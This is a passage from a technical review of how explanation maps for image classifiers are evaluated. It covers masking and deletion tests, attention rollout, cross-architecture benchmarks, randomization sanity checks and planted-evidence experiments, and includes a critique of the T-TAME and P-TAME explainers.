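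MoRF and LeRF provide the most independent evidence on T-TAME, because neither its training nor its tuning used them and they fill masked regions differently than its training did. On VGG-16 and ViT-B-16, T-TAME has the best MoRF of the eight methods and the second-best LeRF, behind RISE. This is good evidence that it ranks regions for these two classifiers at least as well as much slower methods do. On ResNet-50 it comes third on MoRF and seventh on LeRF, so it leads there only on the measures that resemble its training. P-TAME has no such independent evidence, since its loss resembles AD and IC and its tuning used MoRF and LeRF. Its strongest result is probably its AD(15%) of 62.69% on the transformer, where it preserves a tenth more of the confidence than T-TAME, which was trained with almost the same loss and tuned on that measure.

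## Comparisons of attention maps across classifiers

The masking tests of T-TAME and P-TAME barely covered maps made from a transformer's own attention, such as attention rollout. Several other studies compare these maps with gradient and masking methods, but their results for rollout conflict. In two experiments from the same paper, rollout scores far better than Grad-CAM on semiconductor wafers but worse on photographs of factory parts.

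### Scoring the values as well as the order

Deletion and insertion use only the order of a map's values. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), which also uses the magnitudes of the values. It sorts the pixels by map value, splits them into equal-sized groups and adds up the values in each group. It then alters one group at a time, leaving the rest of the image intact, and records how far the classifier's confidence in the predicted class falls.

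For any two groups, the one with the higher total should cause the larger fall. SaCo weights each pair by the difference between the two totals:

SaCo = (differences for pairs in the right order − differences for pairs in the wrong order) / all differences

The result runs from −1 to 1, and a random map gets about 0. Here is an invented map with four groups:

| Group | Total map value | Fall in confidence |
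|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.02 |

The six pairs have differences of 20, 35, 45, 15, 25 and 10, which add up to 150. Only groups 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, with a difference of 15, so SaCo is (135 − 15) / 150 = 0.80. If the map had given these two groups 24 and 21 instead, the mistake would have been smaller and SaCo would be 0.96. Deletion would score both maps the same.

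Because SaCo alters each group separately, it can miss redundant evidence. In the photograph with two dogs, a map that correctly marks both receives a low score if the dogs fall into different groups.

Wu and colleagues found that existing measures struggled to tell advanced methods from random maps. By their own measure, SaCo, combining several layers and using gradients each made attention maps markedly more faithful. Nishankar and colleagues, comparing their benchmark with earlier ones, list Wu and colleagues' as covering only plain vision transformers.

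### What the gradient adds

Two later studies support the finding on gradients with the older deletion and insertion tests. Ayyar and colleagues used a vision transformer that sorts photographs of Mexican buildings into four categories, such as colonial and modern. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* used a transformer that reads a breast MRI scan slice by slice and classifies it as no lesion, benign or malignant. The dataset had 1,022 scans of single breasts, 116 of them for testing. Both studies compared plain rollout with a version that weights the attention by the gradient of the class score.

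| Images | Test | Plain rollout | Rollout with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.296 |
| Buildings | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.861 |
| Breast scans | Deletion | 0.413 | 0.336 |
| Breast scans | Insertion | 0.565 | 0.621 |

The gradient helps in all four rows, though it barely improves insertion for buildings. On the breast scans, a random order of patches scored 0.512 on deletion and 0.505 on insertion, so plain rollout contains some information about what the classifier used.

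Plain rollout may do worse because it gives the same map for every class, while the tests measure confidence in one class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* checked this by averaging each gradient method's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class didn't cancel. Gradient-weighted rollout then scored 0.409 on deletion and 0.537 on insertion, no better overall than plain rollout. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Most of the gradient's benefit here seems to come from making the maps class-specific, although the averaging may also damage them in other ways.

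AttnLRP, which propagates relevance back through the whole network, gave less consistent results. On the photographs of buildings, it beat plain rollout on deletion, with a score of 0.315, but its insertion score of 0.552 was the lowest of seven methods. Its insertion score also varied about five times as much from image to image as those of the other methods, which suggests that AttnLRP works on some photographs and fails badly on others. The correlation with where people looked did not reveal this problem, since it was 0.417 for AttnLRP and 0.410 for rollout.

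### Thirteen methods on eight classifiers

Nishankar and colleagues published the widest comparison in August 2026. They used 13 methods to explain the predicted class for 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the objects had been outlined, with the same image preparation and scoring software throughout. Six of the methods are based on gradients, two are kinds of class activation map (Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++), two are based on attention (rollout and AttnLRP), and three alter the image (RISE, LIME and occlusion, which slides a patch across it).

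The eight classifiers are ResNet-50, the plain ViT-B/16, and six newer transformers. Swin-B computes attention inside small windows, PVT-v2 shrinks the grid that tokens attend to, and MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a sparse grid across the image. MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolutions. The two sizes of EfficientViT use linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation.

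They scored five qualities: faithfulness, localization, robustness, complexity (how concentrated the map is) and computing time. The localization test they ran on all 13 methods, the pointing game, measures how often the map's highest-valued pixel falls inside a box around the object. A random pixel falls inside the box about 61% of the time because the boxes are large.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
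|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | – |

A method that does well on ResNet-50 can therefore do worse than chance on a transformer. Nishankar and colleagues correlated the rankings for every pair of classifiers and found an average correlation of 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. The classifiers also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million weights, so architecture may not be the only cause.

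This is good evidence that a method chosen using ResNet-50 may not suit a transformer. But the rankings are based on localization, so they show that the maps' overlap with the object changes across classifiers, not that their faithfulness does.

Nishankar and colleagues put more trust in a stricter measure, the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's outline. They computed it for six of the methods. Grad-CAM scores 0.51 on Swin-B by this measure, down from a perfect 1.00 by the less strict one. None of the six methods exceeds 0.60 on any classifier, while a random map scores 0.18. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight classifiers.

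#### Rollout's stability

Nishankar and colleagues measured robustness by slightly altering each image three times and recording the largest change in the map. On ViT-B/16, rollout was the most stable method at 0.090, compared with 0.186 for RISE and 0.926 for AttnLRP. But the highest pixel in rollout's map fell inside the box only 64% of the time, barely more often than a random pixel.

Both results are probably due to rollout's maps being nearly flat, with a concentration score of 0.126 against 0.692 for AttnLRP. A completely uniform map would be perfectly stable for any classifier, so rollout's stability is no evidence that it is faithful. The pointing game may also underrate rollout, because the highest point of a nearly flat map is close to arbitrary, but the study doesn't give rollout's score on the outline measure for comparison.

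Robustness scores also depend on the software. Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main experiment and 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues wrote their own version and ran it on 100 images. Grad-CAM++ was still unstable on this classifier after the change, with a median score of 2.03 but a score of 523 on one image. They attribute this to a formula whose denominator can come close to zero when every token attends to every other.

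#### A faithfulness score that separates nothing

The benchmark's main measure of faithfulness is faithfulness correlation. Each of 20 rounds alters 224 randomly chosen pixels, adds up their map values and records the change in the classifier's score. The measure is the correlation between these sums and the score changes. The averages for all methods and classifiers lie between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

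The settings probably explain much of this. Those 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image, and removing them at random locations takes away hardly any evidence. With only 20 rounds, correlations between two unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 across images, which is almost exactly what chance would produce. They also took the absolute value of every map before evaluating it. This makes a region that counts against the class look important, although removing it should raise the class score. Methods that produce negative values, such as AttnLRP, therefore lose information that the test needs.

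The result is therefore a reason to distrust these settings, not evidence that all 13 methods are equally faithful. A related measure, the faithfulness estimate, processes the image 448 pixels at a time and separates the methods somewhat better. On ViT-B/16, RISE had the best score (0.089) and rollout the worst (−0.120), but across all classifiers the differences between methods were not quite significant after correction (p = 0.055).

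Neither statistical test included rollout or AttnLRP, because those two methods could run only on ViT-B/16. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether attention maps are equally good across transformers. Rollout and AttnLRP maps don't exist for most of the newer designs.

### Matching the method to the classifier

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026) tests whether an explanation method is more faithful the more directly it reads the operations the classifier uses to decide. Its main dataset has 172,950 labelled maps, each 64 × 64 pixels, that show where the faulty chips are on a semiconductor wafer. The classifiers sort these maps into nine classes: eight for fault patterns, such as "ring at the edge", and one for wafers without a pattern.

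The study used rollout to explain ViT-Tiny, a plain transformer, and Grad-CAM to explain the other three classifiers. It trained each classifier three times and tested 198 wafers per run. Over all runs, the deletion score (lower is better) averaged 0.211 for ViT-Tiny with rollout and 0.432 to 0.525 for the others, although ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier. The following deletion scores come from one run of each classifier.

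| Classifier and method | Method's map | Random order | RISE | Method's map, blurred filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

In the first three columns of scores, the filler is zero, the value of the empty background around a wafer. Grad-CAM is hardly better than a random order on any of its three classifiers, and slightly worse than random on DenseNet-121. RISE does well on all four classifiers, so they aren't unusually hard to explain, and the problem is using Grad-CAM with these three.

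The pairs differ in resolution as well as directness. Rollout ranks 256 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, whereas Swin-Tiny's last stage has only 2 × 2 cells for an image this small. A map with four cells can rank the quarters of a wafer but can't pick out a scratch. RISE beats rollout without using any of the classifier's internals, which also counts against directness as the main requirement for a good map.

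To separate these factors, the study applied other methods to ViT-Tiny. Last-layer attention alone scored 0.367, between full rollout and a random order, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' claim that combining layers helps. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, which the paper presents as evidence for reading the attention directly. However, an example in the paper shows a completely blank Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny, which provides no ranking. Nishankar and colleagues note that the patch tokens after the last block get no gradient, because only the class token feeds the output. When they took Grad-CAM's features from slightly earlier in the network, the map's highest pixel fell inside the object's box 93% of the time. The score of 0.492 may therefore reflect a poor choice of layer.

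The ResNet-18 in this study has built-in attention that learns a mask for its feature maps. The paper shows these masks for one wafer, where they form coarse patterns by quarter, but doesn't score them. It compares a transformer's self-attention with Grad-CAM but doesn't establish how faithful a convolutional classifier's trained attention is.

### The filler and the kind of image

Much of the order reverses in the last column of the wafer table, where blurred surroundings replaced the removed pixels. ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM came first, and ViT-Tiny with rollout fell to third. The paper argues that blurring a compact cluster of faults leaves some of it visible, so a map that marks exactly the right pixels gets little credit. This explanation is convincing for wafers, where zero means that nothing is there. It also means that the score depends on the combination of classifier, method and filler.

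*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* then repeated the test on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of good and defective materials and products, using classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Rollout on the plain transformer had the worst deletion score, 0.770, and Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 had the best, 0.413. RISE, which had done well on wafers, scored between 0.656 and 0.938. The paper suggests that pretraining gave the classifiers very different internal features.

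Another, simpler possibility is that a blacked-out patch itself looks like a defect. All the test photographs showed defective products, so confidence in "defective" would then stay high whatever the test removed. RISE, which depends on scores for masked images, would get little information about which regions matter. A test that removed patches without leaving a visible hole could check this.

On the same photographs, rollout overlapped most with the hand-marked defects, scoring 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps. The rollout maps were thus the most plausible, and an inspector judging by eye would have chosen them, but they were the least faithful by the deletion test.

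*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared fillers more cleanly, on breast scans, by keeping the classifier and the images fixed. It replaced patches with extreme black, the darkest value in the scan, or extreme white. A fourth version, attention masking, blocked the patch inside the transformer so that no token could attend to it. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies features and gradients cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

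| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches are blacked out, no explanation method is clearly better than a random order. A classifier with no preference among three classes has a confidence of 0.33 in each, so an average of 0.355 for random removal suggests that confidence collapsed almost as soon as any patch turned black. In that case, the test measures the classifier's reaction to the black patches themselves. Attention masking can leave the largest gap between the scores of good maps and random ones.

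Gradient-weighted rollout and Grad-CAM lead in every column, and the gaps between the two are well within the margins of error. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filler. The filler mostly determines whether the test can detect a good map at all. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the comparison would be worth repeating on a stronger one.

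Attention masking cannot be used in comparisons that include a convolutional network, because such a network has no attention to block. These comparisons have to use a filler instead, and the same filler may disturb one network more than another.

Pathologists face the same choice with microscope slides, which are so large that software cuts them into thousands of patches. Classifiers commonly learn an attention weight for each patch and use the weights to combine the patches. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 studies and made recommendations for the field in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They class trainable attention as a built-in explanation but, like Jacovi and Goldberg, insist that it needs the same tests as a post hoc map. The tests they call for are faithfulness, stability and clinical plausibility.

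For such tests, Innani and colleagues advise blurring a region, filling it with neighbouring tissue or varying the stain colours, and they warn against black or solid patches. They also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based method and one masking method, along with any disagreement between them. They base these recommendations on existing literature, not new measurements. The warning about black patches fits the breast scan results, but the wafer results give reason to be cautious about blur, since a blurred cluster of tumour cells may still look like tumour. Many slide classifiers accept any number of patches, so a tester could leave a patch out instead of filling it.

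### The missing trained explainers

None of these comparisons includes a trained explainer such as L-CAM, T-TAME or P-TAME. T-TAME may well outperform rollout, but their separate comparisons with RISE, which appears in both groups of studies, don't establish this. T-TAME had a better MoRF score than RISE on ViT-B/16, and RISE had a better faithfulness estimate than rollout on the same kind of classifier. However, the two comparisons use different measures and different fillers, and changing the filler was enough to reverse the order on wafers.

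A direct test would be to train T-TAME and P-TAME on the same ViT-B/16 and score them alongside plain rollout, gradient-weighted rollout and AttnLRP. Attention masking would suit this test well because neither explainer trains on images altered in that way. P-TAME needs the classifier's gradients but no particular layer or class token, so the same design should run on all eight classifiers in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, whereas rollout runs on only one.

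## Controlled experiments: random weights and planted evidence

In randomization tests and planted-evidence experiments, the experimenter controls what evidence the classifier could have used, whereas masking tests start with a trained classifier that relies on unknown evidence.

### Randomizing the classifier

An edge detector traces the outlines in a photo without a classifier or any training, yet its output can look like a convincing explanation of why a network classified the photo as a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two randomization tests to detect explanation methods that do little more than trace outlines.

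In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the first layer. After each step, they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They got similar results when they randomized single layers and left the others intact.

The second test trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images, the network did no better than guessing. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

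The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed under both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count these methods as passing. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back to the pixels, failed. Its maps of ImageNet photographs stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random, so a user couldn't tell from the map whether the network had been trained. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

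Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave a mixed result. Here is an invented image of four pixels, two of them black:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient, random network | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

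Black pixels get 0 in both maps, whatever the gradient is, so both maps show the object's outline. The rank correlation between the maps is −1 with signs and 0.78 without them. On Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the test photograph stayed recognisable in the maps for many more steps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that looking at maps is a poor way to judge them.

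They also explain why a random network can produce outlines. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the image, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it give a positive output. In a patch of clear sky all nine outputs are equal, so either all are positive or none are, and every pixel in the patch gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing some outputs are positive and others aren't, so the gradient changes there even if the filter is untrained.

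Whether a method passes also depends on how one measures similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small windows, and is 1 if they are identical. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed among the highest, along with that of the two guided methods that failed, so a researcher who used only SSIM might have failed Grad-CAM too. Its SSIM may have stayed high because its maps are coarse and smooth.

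### Two criticisms of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the result. An MNIST image contains only a white digit on a black background. Even a random network responds mostly to the digit, since there is nothing else to respond to, so a correct map highlights the digit for both a random network and a trained one. The two maps look alike even if the explanation method is perfect. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which usually have one main object near the middle.

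In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learned and also which images the experimenter tests it on. To remove its influence, Yona and Greenfeld average over different tasks t that could have produced the image x:

effect of training = sum over t of [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

S is the map, M_t is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. Adebayo and colleagues used only natural tasks, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added an artificial task: they deleted half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps of a whole digit for the trained and random networks.

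This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It doesn't help someone who wants to debug an ImageNet classifier with guided backpropagation, because on ImageNet photographs the maps still look the same for a trained network and one with random weights. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that a method must depend on the classifier to explain it, but they argue that the test, done carefully, is too easy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

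Binder and colleagues raised two further objections in 2023. First, a map of pure noise scores very well on the test, because fresh noise is uncorrelated with the original map. Second, randomizing from the top down leaves too much of the network unchanged. Suppose one feature map in a middle layer has a typical value of 10 and another has a typical value of 1. If the layers above are randomized, the first will still usually contribute about ten times as much to the output, because the random weights applied to each are about the same size on average. A faithful map of the half-random network should therefore still resemble the original, but the test penalises that resemblance.

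Hedström and colleagues replied in 2024 with modified versions of the test, and they recommend randomizing from the bottom up. Randomizing the first layer's weights scrambles the input to every layer above it, so the large values no longer survive in the same places, which addresses the second objection. A noise map still passes whatever the order, because the test only measures whether the map changes.

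A failure is therefore evidence against the explanation method, at least on images where the trained and random networks should use different regions, but a pass shows only that the method doesn't ignore the classifier.

### Randomizing classifiers with built-in maps

The test is simple to run on a built-in map, since the map comes from the same weights that the experimenter randomizes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on HiT, a transformer designed to give an interpretable map over its patches, randomizing the deepest layers first. The maps before and after had little in common, although the Pearson correlation, which compares values, was higher than the rank correlation. A map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong regions, so the paper goes too far when it takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

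The formula for attention rollout does not use the output layer, so randomizing that layer leaves the map unchanged.

### What the test shows for a trained explainer

To test Grad-CAM, the experimenter randomizes the classifier's weights and recomputes the map. A trained explainer has its own weights, learned from the intact classifier. The experimenter can keep these weights or retrain the explainer on the randomized classifier, which is a very different experiment. The experimenter must also choose whether to show the map for the original class or for the randomized classifier's prediction, which will probably be a new and arbitrary class.

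Ntrougkas and colleagues tested T-TAME on ViT-B-16 with one photograph and judged the result by eye. They randomized the transformer from the output layer down to the layer that turns patches into tokens, and reported a major shift in the highlighted regions after randomizing the output layer and the fifth encoder layer. Once the whole transformer was random, the map looked very little like the original. They concluded that this result is expected and desired.

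If the explainer keeps its trained weights, it is certain to pass the randomization test. T-TAME's module computes its map from the transformer's last three blocks. Randomizing those blocks gives the module inputs unlike any it was trained on, so its map changes no matter what it learned. Even a module that had learned only to trace the foreground object, regardless of what the classifier needs, would pass. It would still depend on the transformer's features to find the object, so randomizing them would ruin its map too.

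The reported shift at the output layer is puzzling. That layer comes after the blocks that feed the module, so randomizing it doesn't change the module's input, and the same explainer would produce the same map for the same class. Either the map was for a new predicted class, Ntrougkas and colleagues had retrained the explainer, or the shift appeared only once the encoder blocks were random too, since their sentence can also be read that way. The paper doesn't state which class the maps show or whether they retrained the explainer.

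They also randomized T-TAME's own module, and its maps soon looked like random heat maps. This shows that the maps depend on the module's training, but randomizing an explainer that traced foreground objects would have the same effect.

Ntrougkas and colleagues tested P-TAME more formally by randomizing ResNet-50's weights from the bottom up, as Hedström and colleagues recommend, and measuring SSIM between the old and new maps. SSIM fell sharply at the first step, and they conclude that P-TAME is highly sensitive to the classifier's weights and passes the test.

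P-TAME computes its maps with a separate ResNet-18 and, after training, uses only the predicted class from the classifier it explains. If the explainer is unchanged, its map for "soup bowl" should therefore stay identical, with an SSIM of exactly 1, however much of ResNet-50 is randomized. SSIM fell, so something else must have changed, most likely the predicted class. If randomizing the first layer changes the prediction from "soup bowl" to "espresso", the explainer outputs its espresso map, which differs from the soup bowl map even though the explainer received only the class from ResNet-50.

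Even an explainer that ignored the photograph could pass the test in this form. It could store 1,000 fixed drawings, one per class, and return the one for the predicted class. Its SSIM would also drop as soon as the prediction changed.

Ntrougkas and colleagues may instead have retrained the explainer after each step. That would take at least one pass through ImageNet's training set every time, which one would expect a paper to mention. The P-TAME paper doesn't state whether they retrained the explainer or which class they showed. Their published software package doesn't settle either question, because it lists scripts for training, tuning and printing maps but none for the randomization test.

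The possible set-ups lead to these outcomes:

| Set-up | T-TAME | P-TAME |
|---|---|---|
| Same explainer, same class | Map changes once the blocks that feed the module are random | Map can't change |
| Same explainer, newly predicted class | Map changes because of the class, and later because of the features too | Map changes only because of the class |
| Retrained explainer, same class | Map changes if training on the classifier's outputs shaped it | Map changes if training on the classifier's outputs shaped it |

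Only the last row tests whether the explainer learned anything from the classifier, and that test is easy to pass. A fully random classifier will probably give nearly the same output whichever region is visible. Cross-entropy is then about the same for every mask, so the area penalty alone determines the best map, which is black. The original map isn't black, so the difference between the two shows only that the classifier's outputs had some influence on training.

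The shuffled-label test would suit trained explainers better. A network that has memorised its labels makes confident predictions on its training images, and the explainer can learn from these. An experimenter would train one P-TAME for that network and another for an ordinary one, using the same ResNet-18 for both. Any consistent difference between their maps must then come from the classifiers. Neither the T-TAME paper nor the P-TAME paper reports this test. It also has the weakness that Yona and Greenfeld identified: both networks may well rely on the main object, in which case similar maps would prove nothing. The experimenter therefore needs to know that the two networks use different regions.

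### Planting the evidence

Yona and Greenfeld made such pairs of networks. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST picture at random. They trained one network to identify what, if anything, was added and another to identify the digit, using the same pictures. In a second version, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. The first group contains espresso, banana, acorn, ice cream and gondola, and the second contains baboon, payphone, wok, cauliflower and space heater. The label is always the class from the first group, whichever side it's on. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on these combined images.

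| Images | What the network had to name | Test accuracy | What the maps highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit with added shape | The shape | 0.99 | The shape |
| Digit with added shape | The digit | 0.99 | The digit |
| Pair of photographs | The picture from the first group | about 0.77 | That picture only |

The results in the last column hold for both plain gradients and guided backpropagation. On the photograph pairs, Yona and Greenfeld also made maps for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for the pretrained ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, and these maps highlighted both pictures.

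The design is good because the same picture has two different correct maps, depending on the network, so a method that always highlights the most striking object gets one of them wrong. But the maps are judged only by looking at a few examples, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. The correct map is also less certain than it seems. When a picture contains no added shape, the evidence for "nothing" is the shape's absence, so it's hard to say which pixels a map should mark. With the photograph pairs, a network that recognises a baboon on the left can infer that the answer is on the right. A map that leaves the baboon dark is then incomplete, because the baboon contributed to the answer.

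Yilun Zhou, Booth and colleagues strengthened the argument in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022) by changing both the labels and the images of an existing dataset. Suppose we label photographs "A" or "B" by tossing a coin, then put a small mark on every "A". Nothing else in the photographs now predicts the label, so a network that ignores the mark will average no more than 50% accuracy on new images. If it gets 97% right, it must be using the mark. An explanation map is then scored by the share of its total value that falls on the changed region. If the mark has 12 of the map's 60 units, the share is 20%, so the map puts most of its weight on things that can't have helped the network.

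They applied this to saliency maps, to attention in text classifiers, and to rationales (short extracts that a text model selects as the basis for its answer). They reported several deficiencies and recommended testing new methods this way before deployment. The attention result is relevant to the earlier dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions, but it comes from text classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about vision transformers.

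*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) tests attribution methods on grids of ordinary photographs, each from a different class. The method has to explain the score for one class, and its result is the share of the map's total positive value that falls in that class's photograph. In a grid of four, for example, if the correct photograph receives 6 units and the others receive 1, 2 and 1, the share is 60%. A uniform map would get 25%.

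A low share does not necessarily mean the map is wrong, since the network processes the whole grid. If one photograph shows a rugby ball and its neighbour shows grass, the grass may have raised the score for "rugby ball". Rao and colleagues therefore also rebuilt the networks so that each class score depends on only one photograph in the grid. Any value the map places elsewhere is then certainly wrong. However, the maps explain the rebuilt network rather than the original, as with the refitted VGG in class activation mapping.

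CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), uses computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and questions about them. For "What colour is the small cube?", the program that drew the scene can outline the small cube exactly. One measure is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the outline, and another is the share of its highest-ranked pixels that do. Both measures have the same problem as the photograph pairs. A network may have to compare the small cube with a large one to identify it. The large cube then belongs in a faithful map, but it lies outside the outline.

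*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) doesn't assume which region the network uses and measures it instead. The images show computer-drawn birds whose species differ in parts such as the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program can draw a bird again without its beak, so no black hole is left behind as in an ordinary masking test. The fall in the network's output gives the importance of the beak. Here are invented figures for one bird:

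| Part | Fall in output when removed | Total map value |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.40 | 30 |
| Wings | 0.25 | 40 |
| Tail | 0.05 | 10 |
| Feet | 0.02 | 5 |
| Eyes | 0.01 | 15 |

The map ranks the wings above the beak and scores the eyes too high, so the rank correlation is 0.60. The reference values come from the network itself, so this design avoids the doubts about the baboon and the large cube. Removing one part at a time can still miss redundant evidence, as in the photograph with two dogs.

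Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. According to the overview by Nishankar and colleagues, FunnyBirds covers convolutional networks and plain vision transformers, while CLEVR-XAI and the composite images cover only convolutional networks. None of the three covers newer transformers such as Swin.

### The missing experiment on trained explainers

The T-TAME and P-TAME papers report no planted-evidence test. AHA comes closest with a test that put a white circle on photographs of sunglasses, but its explainer was trained on the original classifier and got only a few extra training steps on the altered one. Puli and colleagues planted a colour patch in collages, and the REAL-X selector never selected it. But that selector explained the labels in a dataset rather than a frozen classifier.

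The most informative experiment on T-TAME and P-TAME would combine the designs above. It would use ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object, with one of ten small shapes pasted into each at a random place and independently of the object. One ResNet-50 would be trained to name the object and another to name the shape, and both would then be frozen. Swapping the shape in a test photograph should change the second network's answer but rarely the first's, which would confirm that the planting worked. A T-TAME and a P-TAME would then be trained from scratch for each network.

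The experiment would measure how much of each map's total value falls on the shape and how much falls on the object. If the explainers reflect their classifiers, the share on the shape might be 70% for the network that classifies shapes and 5% for the one that classifies objects. If they mostly highlight whatever stands out, the two shares would be similar. Grad-CAM and RISE maps of the same two networks would show whether the task is hard for every method.

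P-TAME's two explainers should use the same ResNet-18, so that any difference beyond the variation between repeated training runs comes from the classifiers. Its features have to distinguish the ten shapes, which one can check by training a simple classifier on them. Without this check, a shape that is dark in the explanation could be one that ResNet-18's features don't capture.

Digits on a black background would make the test too easy. When the classifier is a convolutional network, the explainer is trained by blacking out hidden regions, so a black background looks the same hidden or visible. The area penalty would remove the background from the map without lowering the classifier's confidence, and the map would look precise even with little information from the classifier. Photographs have background content that the explainer must learn to exclude.

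A second version of the experiment could paste the same shape into each photograph twice. The classifier needs only one copy to identify the shape, so, given their training objective, T-TAME and P-TAME should often leave the other copy dark. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Doing so would show how much of a classifier's evidence these maps leave out, and would take only a few tens of thousands of photographs, a small number by the standards of the field.

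### Whether artificial images predict natural ones

The usual objection to planted evidence is that it differs from the evidence in real photographs. A pasted circle is small and sharp, and it determines the answer by itself. In a photograph of a rugby match, the evidence is spread over shirts, grass and faces, much of it is redundant, and some of it counts against the answer. A method that finds every pasted circle could therefore still do badly at finding the evidence in such a photograph.

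Success on planted evidence doesn't guarantee that a method's maps are faithful on other images. Guided backpropagation marked the correct object in Yona and Greenfeld's constructed images, but its maps for ImageNet photographs barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. Both results can be right. The constructed images contained a conspicuous object that the network had learned to ignore, and the maps reflected this. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, the map may follow that object's outline whatever the network has learned.

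Failing a planted-evidence test is more informative than passing one. If a method misses a cue that we know decided the classifier's answer in a simple image, we have little reason to trust it on a harder one. But a 7 × 7 map may miss a circle ten pixels wide because its resolution is too low, and the same resolution might be adequate for a classifier that relies on whole animals.

Planting cues in natural photographs, as in the composite images and the coin-toss design, only partly closes the gap, because the background is realistic but the decisive cue is still artificial. Yona and Greenfeld suggest using constructed tasks to find the best method for a particular job, instead of approving or rejecting methods in general. A planted-evidence test is probably a good guide for someone who suspects that a classifier has learned to rely on watermarks or hospital labels, because a pasted mark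 is quite similar to those cues. It's a much weaker guide to why a network prefers one breed of terrier over another.

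## What people have learned from the maps

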